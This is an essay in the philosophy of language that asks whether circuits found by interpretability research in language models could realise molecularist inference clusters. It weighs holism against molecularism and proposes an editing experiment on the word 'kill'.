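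The remainder would be a serious problem if it kept growing, for example if the model could not reliably infer that Caesar died without the mechanism for inferring that he had enemies, and could not infer that he had enemies without the mechanism for yet another inference. A researcher could test for this dependence by removing the mechanism for a plainly collateral inference and checking whether the model still infers that Caesar died. If it usually does, the original circuit's incomplete coverage gives holism little support.

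## Whether reuse and redundancy count against a molecular reading

Incomplete coverage is one of three reasons to doubt that a circuit could be the physical form of an inference cluster. The other two are that circuits share components and that other parts of a model can take over a circuit's work. Nobody appears to have used these findings to argue for or against molecularism in print, so the argument below combines premises from interpretability research and the philosophy of language.

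The closest published discussions rely on other evidence or address other questions. Havlík argues from the role of context in language. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) mentions molecularism only as a position between holism and atomism, and defends holism as a useful way to think about neural language models without claiming that it is true. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) interprets the models through Robert Brandom's theory that inferences fix meaning. Beckmann and Queloz discuss circuits, but they ask whether models understand anything, not which inferences fix a word's meaning.

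### The argument and its two conclusions

1. An inference cluster is bounded. It contains some of the inferences that people make with a word and excludes the rest.
2. A circuit can be an inference cluster only if it has a boundary of its own, the boundary holds under intervention, and the circuit alone does most of what the whole model does on the task.
3. Circuits share components with circuits for other tasks, so they don't have boundaries of their own.
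4. Other components compensate when researchers ablate part of a circuit, and nearly disjoint circuits can do the same task, so the boundaries don't hold under intervention.
5. Circuits often leave out a substantial part of the model's behaviour, so they don't cover enough of it.
6. Therefore, the circuits that researchers have found are not inference clusters.

A circuit must meet all three requirements, so failing one disqualifies it. Premise 3 is the weakest of the three empirical premises, because a molecularist can identify a cluster by what its parts do and how they connect, which makes shared heads matter less. Much of the evidence for premise 4 comes from the indirect-object task, and premise 5 depends on how researchers measure coverage. None of these premises holds for every circuit, but no well-studied circuit clearly meets all three requirements, so the conclusion seems reasonable.

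It is also a modest conclusion. Someone might want to go further and argue that meaning in language models is not molecular at all:

7. If the words a model uses have molecular meanings, each inference cluster has a circuit of its own that meets the three requirements.
8. Therefore, the words that these models use do not have molecular meanings.

This doesn't follow from premises 6 and 7 alone, because premise 6 covers only the circuits found so far. The argument also needs the claim that no undiscovered circuit meets the requirements. Researchers could gather evidence for that claim by studying more tasks, especially tasks closer to word meaning. But more experiments of the same kind could not establish premise 7, because it is a claim about how meanings relate to mechanisms.

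### One cluster with several mechanisms

The obvious objection to premise 7 is that molecularism limits how many inferences fix a meaning, not how many mechanisms carry them out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal state or activity that carries information, from its content, which is what it represents. Premise 7 assumes that a boundary between contents requires a matching boundary between vehicles.

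Something can have a short and definite list of parts even when its representations are duplicated, incomplete or stored alongside others. Suppose that two cookbooks contain the same pancake recipe among many others, and a printing error has removed the last step from one copy. Pancakes would still have a short and definite list of ingredients.

Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, describe a similar phenomenon in living things. They define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output, and they argue that it is present everywhere in biology, from genes to populations. One of their examples is the genetic code. Cells build proteins by reading the letters of RNA three at a time, and six different triplets (UUA, UUG, CUU, CUC, CUA and CUG) all specify the amino acid leucine. A mutation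 that changes CUU to CUC therefore changes the gene but not the protein, and leucine has the same definite composition whichever triplet specifies it.

In degeneracy, the elements have different structures, unlike identical spares. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit fit this description fairly well, because they help produce the same answer but don't all do so in the same way.

According to *Degeneracy and natural selection*, from the notes to *How Emotions Are Made*, Karl Lashley found that rats kept their abilities after he destroyed tissue throughout the cortex, and he wrongly concluded that all neurons are equivalent. He overlooked degeneracy, in which several specialised mechanisms can each perform the same function. The function can then survive many different injuries even if most of the brain contributes nothing to it. Inferring from self-repair that every component of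 a language model contributes to every meaning would be much the same mistake.

Component reuse has a parallel in the brain too. Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, describes theories on which brain circuits established for one purpose often acquire others during evolution or development, in many cases without losing the original one. For example, neurologists long regarded Broca's area as a centre for speech, but it is also active when people prepare movements or recognise others' actions. Psychologists don't infer from this that speaking and preparing to move are the same ability. Similarly, mover heads can help with names, colours and capitals without making these a single topic.

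These parallels undermine premise 7, but they don't show that molecularism is true. A chemist can identify leucine without looking at the genetic code, so biologists know independently that the six triplets have the same product. For "kill", there is no equally uncontroversial way to say which inferences belong to the cluster. A molecularist who says that several mechanisms realise one cluster still has to explain what makes it one cluster.

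### The mixture of mechanisms behind model understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models typically have several mechanisms for the same task, which run in parallel and range from memorised text to general rules. They call this a "motley mix" and compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

Some of their evidence comes from a 2025 study of which weights a model uses widely. Merullo and other researchers measured how much the model's average error rose when its weights changed slightly. Removing the parts that made little difference on average suppressed verbatim recitation and the ability to answer questions from memory, but logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text largely survived. This suggests that some of a model's machinery is general and some serves only particular cases.

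The mixture supports the idea that one inference can have several mechanisms, but also shows that the idea needs a restriction. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112, so 55 plus 71 is 13. The network first memorised its training examples, then developed a general method that represents numbers as angles on circles. For part of its training it had both. Researchers measured each method's performance by ablating the other. Either method could correctly answer sums from the training examples, but only the general one was reliable on new sums.

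By the same standard, memorised sentences about Caesar would not realise the inference from "kill" to "die", even if they led a model to output "Caesar is dead". A molecularist should count a mechanism as realising the inference only if it supports the inference across the whole pattern. This might rule out many circuits that do well on a narrow task.

The mixture is also a problem for the molecularist. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, such as "All A are B" and "All B are C". The researchers found a circuit that processed the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content outweighed it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. A holist could say that even the model's formal inferences depend on what it has learned about apples.

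The molecularist can reply that the correct inference is present and that other mechanisms interfere with it. People are also worse at judging arguments with absurd conclusions, and we don't usually say that this changes what "all" means. But the molecularist needs a reason to treat one mechanism as the source of the real inference and the others as interference, and the circuits alone don't provide one.

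### Drawing the line by what explains behaviour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Michael Devitt among the molecularists who have looked for a principled way to keep a word's meaning from depending on all of its inferences. In *Coming to Our Senses* (1996), Devitt argues from the purposes of ascribing meanings, which are mainly to explain people's behaviour and to learn about the world from what they say. A word's meaning consists of the properties that serve these purposes. On this view, whether an inference belongs to the cluster for "kill" depends on what it helps us explain, not on where it is located in a brain or a model.

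Suppose a woman hears that her neighbour has killed the fox that was taking her hens, and she stops guarding them at night. We can explain this by saying she inferred that the fox was dead. The same explanation works for people whether or not they approve of hunting. If she instead calls the police, we have to mention her belief that killing foxes is illegal, and the explanation works only for people who share that belief.

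Devitt's approach also gives us a reason not to count every inference. We explain behaviour with generalisations, such as that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will usually try to drink from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of holism including Devitt object that holists can't strictly have such generalisations, because no two people with different beliefs would share the belief about the water. If meanings are to help explain behaviour, they have to be coarse enough for people who disagree about other things to share them.

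This criterion probably doesn't give a sharp boundary. Nearly everyone believes that killing people is wrong, and this belief explains much of what they do, so it might belong in the cluster by this criterion. But a distinction can be useful without being sharp. Block points out that there is no principled line between being bald and not being bald, and that we don't conclude that everyone is bald. Likewise, some inferences can be clearly inside or outside the cluster even if others are hard to classify.

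A more serious problem is that the traditional candidates for the cluster may be too few. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, considers the inferences that philosophers have thought true by definition, such as that cats are animals and grown-up kittens. The corresponding inferences for "dog" are that dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. If we look only at the pattern of inferences, ignoring the words, nothing distinguishes "cat" from "dog". Devitt's criterion is less restrictive, so the cluster for "dog" could include the inference to "barks", which explains quite a lot of behaviour around dogs. But the cluster would then contain ordinary factual beliefs, and the molecularist could no longer call it a definition.

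If Devitt is right, premise 7 has no support. A word's cluster would depend on which inferences we need for explanation, and that criterion doesn't require each cluster to have its own circuit.

### Are circuits still evidence of a boundary?

A critic can reply that if any suitable arrangement of parts can realise a cluster, then finding a neat circuit doesn't support molecularism any more than finding an untidy one counts against it. Circuits seemed worth the molecularist's attention because they might show where the meaning-fixing inferences end, and the defence appears to give up using them for that purpose.

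Doubts about the boundaries of circuits strengthen this rejoinder. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They compare it to a living thing, which scientists can study as an organism, a system of organs, or a set of cells, depending on what they want to explain. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs may reasonably divide it differently from someone who wants to detect deception. If so, the boundary of a circuit partly reflects the researcher's purpose. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators in a debate about linguistics and language models, warns that an overly expressive method can find structure that isn't there. It welcomes interpretability research but doubts that it will cleanly settle which algorithms are the real ones.

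I think the rejoinder is right that a circuit's boundary doesn't tell us which inferences fix a meaning. But experiments on mechanisms can still be relevant, because there are limits on how the realisers of a cluster can vary. Whatever realises the inference from "kill" to "die" has to work for new killers and victims, and an intervention that changes all the realisers has to change the inference wherever it occurs. Researchers can therefore look for inferences that interventions preserve or disrupt together, which extends the idea of a causal common factor from one inference to several.

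Suppose a model infers from "Brutus killed Caesar" that Caesar died and that Brutus committed a crime, and every intervention that blocks either inference also blocks the other. It would then be hard to claim that only one of these inferences is basic to the model's use of "kill". Researchers could establish that the two fail together without knowing exactly where either is located.

Some inferentialists would regard even this evidence as irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views, including Brandom's, on which meaning depends on the inferences that speakers should make or that their community endorses. A molecularist of this kind could limit the cluster to a few such norms. The mechanisms inside a speaker or model show only which inferences it actually makes, so they could neither support nor undermine this version of molecularism.

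### The holist's case and what it leaves out

The same findings can seem to favour holism, because components serve many words and tasks, and overlapping circuits form chains that could connect all of them. Grindrod also argues for holism, on the grounds that models learn words from their relations to other words.

Beckmann and Queloz explain that an activated feature can cause an MLP to add related features to the residual stream. In this way, an MLP can connect "cat" to "mammal" and the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco. They call the first connection conceptual and the second factual, but set aside whether the distinction is sharp. If the same mechanism makes both connections, the holist can argue that nothing in the model separates the inferences that fix meaning from the others.

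Shared machinery doesn't show that every inference fixes meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two claims. The first is that whatever determines one word's meaning is connected to whatever determines the meanings of the rest, so that changing one set of determinants changes the others. The second is holism, which says that the meanings themselves also change. To get from the first to the second, the holist must add that every difference in the determinants makes a difference to the meaning.

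That further assumption fails in the following example. A teacher gives an A to the top ten students in a class of 40. If one student's mark rises from 62 to 64, the class average changes, and so does every other student's distance from it. The numbers that determine the grades are all connected, but the grades may well all stay the same. The overlap between circuits shows at most that the determinants of meaning in a model are connected. We would need a theory of meaning to know whether small changes in them matter.

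The holist might also argue that if we can't draw a line between meaning and collateral belief, we have to count everything as part of meaning. Block's point about baldness applies here too. He also notes that the underlying doubt threatens holism as much as molecularism. If only inferences that are true by definition can fix meaning, and no inference is true by definition, it follows that no inferences fix meaning, not that all of them do.

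A position between the two views might suit circuits better than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Akeel Bilgrami's proposal that only the beliefs relevant in a context fix what a word means there. When someone offers us sugar for our coffee, it matters that sugar is sweet but not which plant it comes from. Each context then has a small set of relevant beliefs, as a molecularist would expect, but the set changes from one context to the next. Attribution graphs describe single prompts, so they are more like these local sets than like a fixed cluster. Even if prompts with "kill" use quite different components, it wouldn't follow that all of the model's inferences fix the word's meaning.

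### A test with "kill"

A better experiment would change an inference and measure which other inferences change with it. Nobody appears to have run such a test on "kill", but it could go as follows:

1. Choose a model that reliably infers from "x killed y" that y died and that x committed a crime.
2. Edit one copy of the model so that it infers that y fell asleep instead of that y died. Leave its inferences from "y died" unchanged.
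3. Edit a second copy so that it infers that x did something legal.
4. Check that both edits work with new names and different wording, and adjust them until they are equally successful.
5. Compare both copies with the original on a wide range of other inferences.

The second step would probably be the hardest, because the edit has to change what a verb implies for every subject. ROME, the method Meng and colleagues used to edit a fact about the Eiffel Tower, changes a fact about one particular subject. Deng and colleagues' low success rates with verbs also suggest that this step would not be easy.

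The table shows what we might expect on each view. "Weakens" means that the inference becomes less likely without disappearing.

| Inference tested | Molecularist, "die" edit | Molecularist, "crime" edit | Holist, "die" edit | Holist, "crime" edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brutus killed Caesar, so Caesar can no longer speak | Changes | Stays | Changes | Weakens |
| Brutus killed Caesar, so Brutus caused a death | Changes | Stays | Changes | Weakens |
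| Brutus killed Caesar, so the authorities want to arrest Brutus | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Tom is a bachelor, so Tom is unmarried | Stays | Stays | Weakens slightly | Weakens slightly |

The first two rows matter most. A molecularist expects the dependence to run mainly in one direction. On this view, the model's inferences about arrests depend on its beliefs about what killing is, but its inferences about death should not depend on its beliefs about the law. A holist expects dependence in both directions, with weaker dependence between more distant words.

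Some holists would not accept these predictions. If the meaning of "kill" is the whole set of inferences the model makes with it, then the "crime" edit changes the meaning by definition, even if every other inference stays the same. No result could refute this view. But if the rest of the model's behaviour were unaffected, the supposed change of meaning would explain nothing beyond the edited inference, and on Devitt's criterion we would have no reason to call it a change of meaning.

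Other holists could accept a difference between the two edits and still explain it. Death has many consequences, so the "die" edit might affect more inferences just because it concerns a better-connected belief. A single comparison is therefore not enough. The researcher should edit dozens of inferences about killing, including collateral ones with many consequences, such as the belief that killing is wrong. She could then measure how often each inference survives edits to the others. If molecularism is right, a small group of inferences should survive nearly every edit outside the group, with a clear gap between their survival rates and those of the rest. If holism is right, the survival rates should form a continuous range.

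The changes might also spread well beyond a few inferences but stop short of the whole language. That would fit Havlík's semantic fragmentism. He suggests that the unit of meaning is a body of language just large enough that we can add expressions without changing the meanings of those already in it.

Even the clearest result in the molecularist's favour would leave some doubt, because a fact stated thousands of times in the training data might also survive every edit without being part of what anyone means by a word. The test could show that the model has a stable core of inferences about killing, but the molecularist would still need something like Devitt's criterion to argue that this core is the meaning of the word.

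### How self-repair could spoil the result

Later components might partly undo an edit, and might undo one edit more than the other. In this invented example, the related inference for the "die" edit is that Caesar can no longer speak, and for the "crime" edit it is that the authorities want to arrest Brutus. In both cases, the related inference loses half as many points as the edited inference.

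| | "Die" edit | "Crime" edit |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the edited inference before repair | 4 | 2 |
| Amount that later components restore | 3 | 0 |
| Remaining fall | 1 | 2 |
| Fall in the related inference | 0.5 | 1 |
| Related fall for each point of remaining fall | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the researcher compared only the related inferences, she would think the inference about crime affects the rest of the model twice as much as the one about death. Dividing by the remaining fall corrects this, which is why the two edits should be equally successful before she compares them.

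But the correction works only if the repair restores the same information that the related inference uses. Suppose later components raise the score of "died" just before the output, too late to affect anything else. The related inference would then fall by 2 points while the edited one fell by only 1. The "die" edit would seem to spread four times as strongly as the "crime" edit, and the researcher might mistake this for support for molecularism. She can guard against this by measuring direct effects before and after the edit, to see which components responded and where they are in the model.

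Compensation can also make an edit's effects seem to spread further than they do. Components that lower the score of the leading candidate, such as the erasing MLPs in Chinchilla 7B, might start to lower the score of "asleep" after the "die" edit and lower the score of "dead" less. The scores of several words could then change even if the model's inferences about killing did not. A useful control would be an equally large edit in the same layers that is unrelated to death or crime. If an inference changes just as much after the control edit, its change after the "die" edit is probably a side effect of editing.

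Finally, an edit might miss a backup, as in the toy language when the speaker's backup state still linked "a" to John. In texts where the backup has more influence, the model might again infer that Caesar died, which could look as if the meaning of "kill" varied with context. To check, the researcher could ablate the components she edited. If the model starts inferring again that Caesar died, at least one mechanism still produces the old inference, and she would have to edit that too before comparing the two copies.
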